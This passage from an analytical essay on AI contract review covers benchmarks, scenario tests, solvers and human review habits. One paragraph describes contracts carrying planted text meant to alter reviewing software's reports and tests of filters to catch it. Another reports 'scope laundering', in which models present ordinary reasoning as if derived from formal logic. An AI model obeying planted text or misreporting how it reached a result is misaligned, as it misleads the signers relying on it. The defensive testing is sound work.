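The general-purpose models' errors are more informative than their ranking. The models often confirmed that a contract dealt with a subject without checking the number in the clause, and they passed a clause that met only one of two required conditions. They were also unreliable at confirming that a required statement was absent. In the software contract, such a model might report that the customer can exit on notice but not mention that the notice period is 90 days instead of 60. Lewis (2026), LegalOn's chief executive, argues for the benchmark in *What Legal AI Benchmarks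 Reveal That Model Names Don’t*, but concedes that no benchmark replaces testing a tool on one's own contracts.

Thomson Reuters tested its own product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports that it finished each task in under eight minutes. Experienced attorneys found its answer stronger than the expert-written one on nearly 40% of the tasks and no stronger on the rest. Human lawyers set the standard, which is an advantage over LegalOn's test. But the tasks cover legal work in general, and the one Alexander describes is a memo about an antitrust complaint, so the result is weak evidence of how well CoCounsel finds faults in a contract.

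*Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) describes a November 2025 test by Harvey of its own product, which also included human lawyers for comparison. The test covered contract extraction, the conversion of a contract's terms into structured data. Like the older clause-finding benchmarks, it is most relevant to someone who already knows which terms to look for.

A contract can also contain text meant to change what reviewing software reports to its user. There are few documented cases so far. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven ready-made filters meant to catch such text. All three authors work for Ivo, which sells contract review software. Some filters raised false alarms on up to 92% of Ivo's 683 ordinary contracts, and others missed most of the planted cases. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading general-purpose model,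 raised no false alarms and detected far more of the planted cases.

### Answering questions about contract law

One result seems hard to reconcile with these modest scores. In the Stanford-led study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professors of contract law to write questions like those students bring to office hours. The professors answered some of the 40 selected questions themselves, then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student.

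Professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons, and every professor preferred the AI answers on average. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual colleagues ranged from 1% to almost 40%. Longer answers tended to be preferred, but length and style explained only part of the AI systems' advantage.

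The AI answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that had access to the course's casebook. These were leading systems in August 2025, when the professors compared the answers. The researchers later had another language model judge newer systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked highest.

A student who asks whether a waiver of consequential damages limits what a customer can recover after a data breach has already identified the issue, which is the hardest part of the review. Someone with a 40-clause draft has no such question to start from, and may not know that the waiver has anything to do with data breaches. Shin's results show the same contrast within a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice section of Japan's 2026 bar exam, but covered less than half of the points in the contract review test.

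The study's standard of success also differs from a signer's. The professors chose the better of two answers, and the better answer can still leave something out. A signer needs to know whether the review missed anything, and reading the review won't reveal that. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, observes in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that legal questions often have no single right answer and that two opposing arguments can both be good. But much of a contract review does have a single right answer, such as whether the carve-out cites the clause that contains the cap, and a well-argued answer that gets this wrong is of no use to the firm.

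Salinas and colleagues limit their conclusion to short answers like those given in office hours. Within that limit, the study is encouraging for the owner, because a model that misses clause 8.3 in a general review may well explain it correctly when someone asks, "If hackers steal our customers' data, which clauses limit what the vendor has to pay us?"

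## Testing the document against what the signer expects

A reviewer can remove every fault from a contract and still leave the signer with the wrong deal. Suppose the software contract caps the vendor's liability for everything at $120,000, requires 90 days' notice and renews for two more years, all in clear, consistent clauses. The draft is wrong only because it differs from the owner's intent list, and most fault-finding benchmarks include nothing equivalent to that list.

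The owner can make that comparison by imagining an event and working out what would happen under the contract. A more demanding method is to translate the contract into logic and have a program search for any event that breaks one of the owner's rules.

### Scenario tests

A scenario test checks whether a document, applied to a set of imagined facts, gives the outcome the signer expects. Programmers test software in much the same way, by running it on inputs for which they already know the right answer.

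The owner starts by turning one item on the intent list into an event with dates and amounts. "Unlimited liability for data breaches" might become a scenario in which hackers steal the firm's customer data in month 8 because the vendor neglected its security obligations, and the firm loses $500,000. The loss has to exceed the cap for the test to catch a draft that omits the carve-out. The firm would recover all of a $100,000 loss, which is below the cap, with or without the carve-out.

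Next, the owner writes down the expected outcome without showing it to the language model. In a new conversation, the owner gives the model the contract and the facts and asks it to work out who owes what and cite the clauses that produce that result. If the prompt included the expected $500,000, the model could look for wording to support that figure instead of working out the amount from the contract.

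Suppose the draft has several of the problems described earlier. It has no carve-out, it renews for two years, it allows exit only during the initial term, and its ban on reusing data doesn't mention subcontractors. Three tests would go like this:

| Imagined facts | The owner expects | The draft's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the firm's data in month 8, and the firm loses $500,000 | The vendor pays $500,000 | The vendor pays $120,000 |
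| Nobody sends a notice, and the firm tries to leave at the start of month 25 | The firm owes nothing more | The firm owes $240,000 |
| The vendor's hosting company trains a model on the firm's data | The contract forbids it | The contract doesn't mention it |

The second test finds the harmful combination of the renewal and exit clauses without anyone having to notice that the two are connected.

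A mismatch may mean that the draft is wrong, but the model may also have misread a clause, or the owner may have expected something that was never part of the deal. The owner therefore has to read the cited clauses before asking for a change. It also helps to include a test that should go against the firm, such as an outage that costs it $200,000, for which the vendor should pay only $120,000. If the model's answer is still the full $200,000, its favourable answers on other tests are weak evidence.

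### How reliably models apply a contract to facts

In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026) wrote 58 life insurance scenarios, such as a suicide 13 months after the policy began, and had three models apply each one to ten simplified contracts. The models had to label the claim as covered, denied or not applicable, and cite a clause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 87.8% of the time, ChatGPT-5.3 72.9% and Gemini-3 65.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also drafted the contracts, which may have helped it.

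Most of the errors involved subjects that the contract didn't mention. In 207 of the 1,740 answers, a model labelled a claim "denied" when the contract had no clause on the subject. One policy didn't mention loans, and all three models answered "denied". A policyholder gets no money whether a claim is "denied" or "not applicable", and if those count as the same answer, the three models together were right about 88% of the time. But in 149 of the remaining 209 errors, a model answered that the contract gave cover when it did not, which is more dangerous for someone about to sign.

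What a contract leaves out can also help the person asking. In one scenario, a drunk driver died in an accident, and most of the policies covered the death because they had no exclusion for alcohol. The models still rejected the claim in many of their answers. The software contract doesn't mention subcontractors, so the hosting company is probably free to use the data. It also doesn't mention leaving during the renewal period, so the firm can't leave then. The owner should therefore ask the model to say separately whether the contract permits something, forbids it or doesn't mention it, and then ask what the effect is if it isn't mentioned.

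Asking several models has limited benefit. In Mridul and colleagues' results, at least two of the three models were right in 83.8% of cases, so a majority vote would have done worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. In 5.7% of cases all three agreed on a wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have alerted the owner to the error.

Repeating the question may not help either. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) gave seven models nine claims under a simplified hospital insurance policy, ten times each. Five of the models got the same two claims wrong every time. In one of those claims, an off-duty police officer's son had bitten him on the ankle. The policy excluded injuries arising from police service, and the models struggled to separate being a police officer from being hurt on the job. These models are now old, but getting the same answer repeatedly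 still doesn't show that it is right.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Scenario tests cover only the events that somebody thought of. In formal checking, a person or a model translates the clauses into logical formulas, and a program called a solver searches for values that make the formulas true. Most solvers used in this work are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which can handle arithmetic as well as true-or-false logic. The solver reasons about all possible values at once rather than trying them one by one, so if it reports that no values make the formulas true, it has proved that none exist.

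The owner's question is: "Is there a data-breach loss the firm cannot fully recover?" Let L be the firm's loss in whole dollars from a data breach for which the vendor is responsible, and R the amount the firm recovers. In the draft without the carve-out,

> R = min(L, 120,000)

The owner's rule is that R = L for every data breach. To test the rule, one asks the solver for a case that breaks it:

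> Find L such that R < L

The solver returns L = 120,001, the smallest loss that breaks the rule. The firm recovers $120,000 and is a dollar short. Any larger loss would break the rule too, but one counterexample is enough to show that the draft doesn't do what the owner wants. The owner didn't have to think of testing a loss above the cap.

With the carve-out back in the contract, R = L for data breaches, so no value of L satisfies R < L. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the rule holds for a loss of any size.

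Clause 8.3 undoes the carve-out by waiving consequential damages. With that clause added, R = L − C, where C is the part of the loss that a court would class as consequential. The solver can then disprove the rule with any breach in which C is at least a dollar. But if whoever translated the contract left out C, the solver would prove that the firm recovers everything.

### Catala and the structure of legal rules

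Ordinary programming languages don't suit legal rules well, because a legal text tends to state a general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages away. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, introduced a programming language that keeps this order, so that a lawyer can compare each paragraph with its code. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, give the example of an income tax with a general rate of 20%, a rate of 10% for households earning no more than $10,000, and a rate of 15% for households with three or more children:

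> ⟨ ⟨income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%⟩, ⟨children ≥ 3 :- 15%⟩ | true :- 20% ⟩

The exceptions come before the vertical bar and the general rule after it. The program uses the general rule if no exception applies, and the exception if exactly one does. A household with three children and an income of $9,000 meets both exceptions, so the program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them. It also reports an error if no rule covers a case.

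The liability clauses fit this pattern, with clause 8.1 as the general rule and clause 8.2 as the exception. If another clause set a $1 million cap for breaches of the security section, a data breach caused by poor security would trigger both exceptions. A human reader might be reassured by what look like two protections, but Catala would report the conflict.

CUTECat uses a solver to generate test cases for Catala programs. Goutagny and colleagues put faults into 20 copies of a program for French housing benefits, and the tool found all 20, in about half a second each on average. On the full program, it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours. Lawyers have to check such cases by hand, and a solver tends to produce awkward amounts like $10,000.01, so the tool generates round numbers where it can.

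Experts wrote the programs behind these results by hand, which is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to translate about 15% of one section of the US tax code. They also limit Catala to rules that leave little room for judgment, such as taxes, benefits and private billing contracts. In the software contract, such rules would include the fees, the notice dates and the cap.

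*Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) takes contracts written in Stipula, another legal programming language, and automatically generates a scenario for each sequence of steps that a contract allows from start to finish. Most contracts are in English, so a small firm would need a language model to translate them into Stipula first.

### Plain answers, logic and solvers compared

Early attempts at letting a model translate went badly. Kant and colleagues also had their seven models turn the hospital policy into Prolog, a logic programming language, without guidance on how to structure it. Accuracy fell for six of the seven, including GPT-4o (from 78% to 60%) and Llama 3.1 405B (from 78% to 41%). DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the policy's exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so the insurer could refuse a claim only if, for example, the claimant was both working as a firefighter and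 at least 80 years old.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., June 2026) compared three methods on real non-disclosure agreements from ContractNLI, the older benchmark in which a model decides whether a contract supports a statement. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated the contract and the statement into logic and reasoned about the formulas itself. In the third, it translated them and the solver Z3 worked out the answer.

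The researchers first made the benchmark's answers stricter. The contract text supports a statement only if the statement cannot be false when the text is true, and contradicts it only if the two cannot both be true. Everything else is neutral. For example, one agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most lawyers would say that this includes spoken information, but under the strict test the answer is neutral because the text does not state that speaking is a way of disclosing.

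The final set had 610 examples. The last column of the table shows how often the model's code was still unusable after three rounds of repair.

| Model | Plain answer | Model reasons in logic | Translation plus solver | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
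| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%. The solver improved on the plain answer only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model that always produced usable code. Claude's solver result is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of its mistakes adds up to about 12%, not 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, the solver was the best method for that model. The two people who labelled the examples agreed only 81% of the time, so we shouldn't expect scores much higher than Claude's 83%.

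Overall accuracy matters less to a signer than whether the model wrongly says the contract guarantees something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in 20.3% of all examples when answering directly and in 3.9% when using the solver. The rate also fell for the other four models, though partly because unusable code gives no answer. With a solver, the more common error is a result saying that the text doesn't settle the matter, which the signer can address by adding a sentence to the contract.

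The second method scored well partly for the wrong reasons. Models often reported a result as if it came from the formulas when a solver given the same formulas reached a different one. They had evidently used ordinary reasoning instead. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% without the invalid inputs). In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, models overlooked a constraint in the formulas and missed a conclusion that the solver found.

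Some translations also added terms that weren't in the contract. One clause required a party to return materials on request, and the model's version added permissions and a duty that outlasted the agreement. If a model translating the software contract assumed that the vendor must always compensate for a data breach, because many contracts require it, the solver would confirm a protection that the firm doesn't have.

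### The "Closing the Loop" proposal

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a system in which a language model may make mistakes as long as a separate program catches them. The model translates legal text into an extended version of Catala that can also express duties, permissions and dates. A small checking program with no language model looks for gaps and conflicts and uses a solver to test stated rules. The model then explains the result using a record of each step. The checker's verdicts would also be used to train the model to translate better.

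The system would prove results only where the law works like a calculation. For German filing deadlines, for example, it would prove that a deadline can never fall before the event that triggers it. The firm's 60-day notice period is a similar problem. If the law requires judgment, the system would check only that the argument covers every required step in the right order.

Heydari and Leowald say they have not benchmarked this design, and the results they cite come from other work. AI systems have proved difficult theorems by working with proof checkers. GPT-4.1 wrote Catala code for French tax law that followed the language's grammar 88.8% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether the code matched the law. They also cite Kant and colleagues, who got better results when they gave the model a structure for its translation.

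Heydari and Leowald accept that if the translation contains the wrong rule, the checker will verify a wrong conclusion. They argue that this gap is strictly smaller than the problems of an ordinary language model, which can misread the rule and also miscalculate or invent things. That would be true if models misread rules equally often when translating them into code and when answering directly, but translating is harder, and in both comparisons above most models did worse when they had to translate. The design looks promising for deadlines and payments, but no one has yet shown that it works on contracts.

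### Explaining the solver's answer

After the solver finishes, somebody has to explain the answer to the owner. This is easy to get wrong because "unsatisfiable" sounds like bad news, but in the data-breach query it means that the firm is fully protected.

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five fairly small models a correct solver result and asked them to report it. In neutral conditions, the models reversed the result in only four of 240 cases, all involving Llama 3.1 8B. The models did much worse when misleading text from an outside source accompanied the result. The test used short logic puzzles with yes-or-no answers, so explaining a result about a 40-clause contract would probably be harder.

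A simple remedy is to have an ordinary program convert the solver's verdict into a fixed sentence, such as "The firm cannot recover all of a $120,001 loss", and show it directly to the owner. The model can add an explanation underneath, but the owner doesn't have to depend on it.

### Checking the translation

Checking a translation into a formula is harder than checking a calculation. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if every outcome it allows is one the user intends, and complete if it allows every outcome the user intends. Suppose the owner wants the vendor to pay in full for any leak but accepts a cap on payments for outages. A formula that requires full payment only for leaks from the vendor's own servers isn't sound, because it allows a capped payment for a leak at the hosting company. A formula that also requires full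 payment for outages isn't complete, because it rules out the cap the owner accepted. No program can check either property automatically, since only the user knows what they meant.

The solver's verdict may not reveal a bad translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing an inequality sign changes a formula's meaning, yet the solver reports "satisfiable" for both versions. A formula requiring at least 60 days' notice and one requiring at most 60 would both pass if the solver checked only whether some notice period satisfies each formula.

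People can miss such a mistake too. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students a short Catala program with one inequality sign deliberately reversed. After a briefing and a question session, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for people who had never programmed, but it is a poor result for an owner who would rely on such a certificate.

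One alternative is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses this round trip to find which translation step failed and repairs only that step.

Monty, the tool presented in Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali's *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), compares the back-translation with the original clause by clause. If two plausible readings remain, it finds a concrete case where they give different outcomes and asks the user which one they intended. With a fairly small model, the share of correct translations among those it returned rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. The tasks were statements about Java programs, and the questions were answered by an automated stand-in that already knew the right answers, not by a real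 user.

The idea should still apply to contracts. Although few owners could check a formula, any owner can answer the question, "If the data leaks from the hosting company, should the vendor still pay everything?"

### When translations disagree

In response to these problems, defenders of formal methods make the good point that a failed translation can itself be informative. If two careful translators turn the same clause into different formulas, the clause may be ambiguous, and the signer would rather learn this before a dispute.

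*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) tested this on ten provisions of European Union law. Nine leading models each translated the provisions into trees of conditions, and a solver searched for cases where two translations of the same provision gave different results. Of the 304 pairs of translations that overlapped enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. A language model then turned selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

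One story concerned a system, sold to the police, that infers people's race from their faces. The system was illegal under the EU's AI Act in four models' translations and legal in four others, depending on how broadly each translation applied an exception for law enforcement. The European Commission and civil society groups disagree about the same exception, so the method had found a real ambiguity.

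Another disagreement came from a mistake. In a case where a gym had limited its liability for injuries to €500, one model required both of two conditions when the law required either. Two models on opposite sides of that disagreement also shared a different error about the same provision, which the comparison couldn't detect because they agreed on it.

Evidence from other fields supports the reply. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) finds that translating the requirements for medical devices several times exposes hidden ambiguity. In French housing law, CUTECat's search found a conflict over people who rent a bedroom they share with roommates. Merigoux had earlier found the same conflict by hand and asked the public agencies about it, but they thought the case unlikely and offered no interpretation.

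Wang and colleagues suggest that in contract review, when the solver finds that the text doesn't settle a question, it could also find the smallest set of added assumptions that would settle it. A lawyer could then accept or reject those assumptions without specifying all the background law in advance. In the software contract, one such assumption might be that "the Vendor" includes its subcontractors, which the owner could write into the clause.

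The reply works when translations fail or disagree, but not when every model makes the same assumption. Models learn from similar contracts, so they are likely to share assumptions.

### Vague words and missing expectations

Some clauses have no exact translation. If the vendor must take "commercially reasonable" security measures, a solver can treat "the measures are reasonable" as true or false but can't work out which. A language model will usually give an answer, which may be worse than giving none. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the puzzle of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park, and objects that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a contested word assumes there is one right answer.

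The owner can run the scenario twice, once assuming the vendor's security was reasonable and once assuming it wasn't. If the firm recovers $500,000 in one case and nothing in the other, the outcome depends on how a court will interpret "reasonable." The owner might then replace that word with specific duties, such as encrypting the data and installing security updates within 30 days.

The hardest expectations to test are those nobody wrote down. The owner's intent list, for example, doesn't mention transfers of the contract. A solver could correctly prove that the firm is entitled to recover any data-breach loss in full, but the firm would still recover nothing if the vendor used the assignment clause to transfer the contract to a company with no money.

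A model can suggest events the owner forgot, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or the sale of its business. Its suggestions are likely to be better for standard terms than for negotiated ones. In *Generative Gap Filling*, models picked the right clause for a gap much less often when it was an indemnity (61%) than overall. A model also lacks access to facts that only people at the firm know. If the firm has promised its largest customer that it will delete all data within 30 days of a request, the software contract needs a matching duty, but the tests won't cover that duty until somebody at the firm adds it to the list.

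## Why people approve drafts they have not checked

Scenario tests and second opinions help only if somebody does them and acts on the results. Most people who accept a seller's terms online never open them, and a lawyer hired to check a contract may have reasons not to raise problems.

### How few people open the terms

The best field data on whether people read contracts come from online software shops. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

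Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. The data came from American households that let a research company record every page they visited, so the results didn't depend on people reporting what they had read. In 120,545 visits to software retailers, shoppers opened a licence 55 times. Of the 5,509 visits that reached the checkout, shoppers opened the licence in five. A licence counted as opened if it was on screen for at least one second. The median viewing time was 29 seconds, long enough to read about 130 words of a licence that averaged 2,277.

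It is reasonable to skip the licence for a cheap program. Some economists have argued that it is also safe, because a minority of careful readers protects everyone else. If the terms are bad, the readers buy elsewhere, and a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone decent terms. Bakos and colleagues worked out how large that minority would have to be. In a simplified version of their calculation, φ is the share of buyers who read the terms, p is the price, and c is what better terms cost the seller per sale. Suppose the product costs nothing else to supply, every reader refuses bad terms, and everyone else buys regardless. The seller then earns p − c per customer with good terms and (1 − φ)p with bad ones, so good terms pay only if

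> φ ≥ c / p

The researchers estimated that one generous term, a year of maintenance and support, costs about 20% of the price. At least a fifth of buyers would have to read the terms to make offering it worthwhile for sellers, about a hundred times the share who opened them. Sellers may still offer fair terms to protect their reputation. The signer of a newly generated contract has even less protection from other readers, because nobody has signed that document before.

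*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. The few who did read it were equally likely to buy however one-sided its terms were.

Experiments show that people will accept very bad terms without noticing them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018), 543 people signed up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The terms should take about 16 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Of the participants, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed the planted clauses, so most of those who refused had not noticed the clauses either.

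*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". The paper cites an earlier survey in which 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, but 77.6% of participants in the experiment agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. A manager who asks a colleague "Did you read the contract?" may therefore get an unreliable answer.

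The participants believed they were evaluating a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little to lose. The owner of a firm about to spend $240,000 has much more reason to read. But people skip commercial terms too, as the operations manager in the vaccine case did with the carrier's conditions.

### Why legal prose is hard to read

An owner who does open the draft may still struggle with it. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about 10 million words. Contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitals and centre-embedded clauses. A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause and splits it in two, as in this example:

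> The Customer may terminate this Agreement if the Vendor receives notice of a breach from the Customer and fails to repair it within 30 days.

The reader has to remember "The Customer may" for 19 words before learning what the customer may do. A plainer version would be "The Vendor has 30 days to repair a breach after the Customer gives notice. If it fails, the Customer may end this Agreement."

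In two experiments with 184 people, Martínez and colleagues found that readers, even experienced ones, remembered and understood less of a passage when it had certain features common in contracts. Centre-embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another, harmed recall more than the other features did. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from sentence structure, which a drafter could simplify without changing the terms of the deal.

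A later study by the same researchers tested 105 American attorneys, who also found legalese harder than plain English, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. A drafting specialist argues in Adams on Contract Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that design flaws make that study misleading. The earlier experiments still give some reason to think that experience doesn't remove the problem.

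Language models can easily rewrite contract sentences in plain language. In *Contracts rethought and redesigned*, Autto, Haapio and Nuottila (2024) point out that most people who read contracts have no law degree. They used ChatGPT to write plain explanations, headings and summaries, and they give examples, but they did not test whether readers understood more.

Plain wording would help the owner understand a clause, but it would do less to help them notice what is missing. "The Vendor never has to pay more than twelve months' Fees" is clear, but it doesn't prompt the reader to ask about data breaches. An owner who reads only a model's plain summary still hasn't checked the contract, because the summary could be wrong.

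### Why a lawyer's review can fall short

The owner could pay a lawyer to review the draft, but Zacks (2015) argues in *Contract Review* that reviewing lawyers have predictable weaknesses that the drafting lawyer can exploit. He bases this on research in psychology and economics, not on an experiment with contracts.

One weakness is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Suppose a buyer's draft gives the buyer seven years to sue the seller. Zacks expects the seller's lawyer to counter with a longer period than if the draft had said three years, even if the lawyer had the same period in mind in both cases before reading it. Similarly, the final contract is more likely to include some limit on damages if the draft had one.

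People also tend to leave things as they are, and they regret harm they caused by acting more than harm they allowed by doing nothing. A lawyer who delays the deal to fight over a clause will annoy the client this week. If the lawyer lets the clause pass, the harm may come years later or never, and lawyers, like other people, tend to underestimate that risk. Long drafts make this worse because they contain more clauses to let pass.

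The drafter can make the reviewer's work harder by scattering definitions around the document, or leave out a term in the hope that nobody will think of it. Zacks also cites a 1979 experiment in which novices asked few questions about material that was too difficult for them. An owner who has no questions about the liability section may not understand it well enough to ask any.

Reviewers can also have incentives to check less carefully. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same for twenty minutes' work as for three hours'. (Hourly billing creates the opposite incentive, to do unnecessary work.) A lawyer who wants the client's next deal, or more referrals from the other side's lawyer, also has a reason not to be difficult. Clients who want the deal to close can add to the pressure by setting a tight deadline or asking for a "light touch".

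Clients may also think the lawyer is worrying about the wrong things. Autto and colleagues reproduce a 2022 survey in which contract negotiators negotiated limitation of liability more often than any other term but ranked it only tenth in importance. They ranked the scope and goals of the deal first. Those priorities are sensible when a deal goes well, but they make a lawyer who delays a contract over one clause look like an obstacle.

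Experience should help, since an expert needs less effort for each point and knows which terms are normal. But the research Zacks cites is mixed on whether experts resist anchoring. His argument about the direction of these pressures is convincing, but it doesn't establish how many faults they cause a lawyer to miss.

Even random numbers can act as anchors, so anchoring doesn't require a cunning opponent. If a model's draft includes 90 days' notice by default, the owner may bargain it down to 75 and feel satisfied, even though the figure on the intent list is 60. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls an AI draft "the most seductive anchor imaginable" because it looks exactly like a lawyer's work. The piece is commentary on the website of a company that sells legal AI, and it doesn't measure the effect on contracts.

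The social pressures in Zacks's account are weaker while the owner is working alone with the model. The owner can ask for the liability clause to be rewritten ten times without offending anyone or risking a deal. Once the vendor has the draft, every change could cause friction, so an unchecked draft becomes harder to correct.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It often starts for an understandable reason, since checking a tool's answer feels like a waste of time when the last fifty were right. A wrong answer may also sound as confident as a right one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found confident errors at rates of up to 31.7%. The models had particular trouble with recent changes to statutes, including India's 2018 amendments to its law on enforcing contracts.

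The same paper surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. The experience may not have caused the checking, since careful students may find more fabrications. If it did, people learn to check by running into errors, and those who work on contracts have less chance to learn this way. A fabricated case can embarrass a lawyer within days, while a missing carve-out does no visible harm until there is a data breach, which may never happen.

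Attention also falls when faults are rare. Spellbook's count of signed contracts found about two serious drafting mistakes per 100 licence and service agreements. At that rate, a manager who signs one such agreement a month would meet a serious mistake about once every four years. In the meantime, careful reading and skimming would produce the same result, except that skimming is faster. (Adverse terms that aren't drafting mistakes may be more common, but a manager who doesn't recognise them won't learn from them.)

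People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but the evidence for this comes mainly from work other than contract review, such as laboratory searches modelled on baggage screening. Screeners look at each image for a few seconds, while a contract reader can take an afternoon and search for specific terms, so the size of the effect may be quite different. The reason for it should still apply to contracts, since people stop looking hard for things they almost never find. Better drafting tools could lead readers to miss a larger share of faults, because the remaining ones would be rarer and harder to see.

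Court filings show that lawyers miss AI errors even when the errors are easy to check. By 9 June 2026, a public database had listed 1,598 court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most involving fabricated material (Law Gazette, 2026). The News reports that a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted statutes. The firm advises OpenAI on the responsible use of AI, so it probably knew the risk.

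Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, so these cases don't show how often AI makes errors. As David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka writes in the Law Gazette, a cited rule either exists or doesn't, which makes an invented rule the most obvious kind of AI error. A slanted definition of "Affiliate" is harder to spot. In litigation, the judge and the opponent also have reason to check citations. No judge reads a contract before it is signed, and the vendor may benefit from a mistake in it.

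An AI tool can also introduce errors into text that was correct. Midwest Frontier AI quotes a February 2026 memorandum from a lawyer who had used AI to help cut a brief to the word limit and had not noticed that it changed the brief. An owner who asks a model to shorten the software contract could similarly lose "or its subcontractors" from the definition of "Data Breach". If the owner had read the earlier version carefully, they would be more confident and perhaps less likely to read the new one. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that ordinary proofreading skills don't suit such errors. This seems right, because a proofreader looks for text that reads badly, and the shortened definition would read well.

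### Trials with law students

Controlled trials of people working with AI have had more favourable results. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster on every kind of task, but it improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most.

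In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, experienced law students did six legal tasks with tools newer than GPT-4, including one that looks up legal sources and another that reasons at length before answering. One of the researchers writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that the evidence is starting to favour lawyers who use AI over those who don't. The researcher also acknowledges that correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, or produced worse results than people working alone, especially when the lawyers were highly skilled.

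How an AI tool presents its help may matter as much as which model it uses. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on, some with AI-generated summaries and some with AI-generated highlighting. Highlighting made the students more efficient. It also keeps readers in the original document, where they can notice things the model did not mark, while a summary can end up being read instead of the document.

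A 2026 trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students tested whether using AI weakens a person's own reasoning. The researchers were Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The students combined legal materials, applied the rules to facts and revised their analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it. This suggests that starting with AI does not always harm a person's judgment. Schwarcz also discusses risks in using AI to revise work, the stage at which the brief went wrong.

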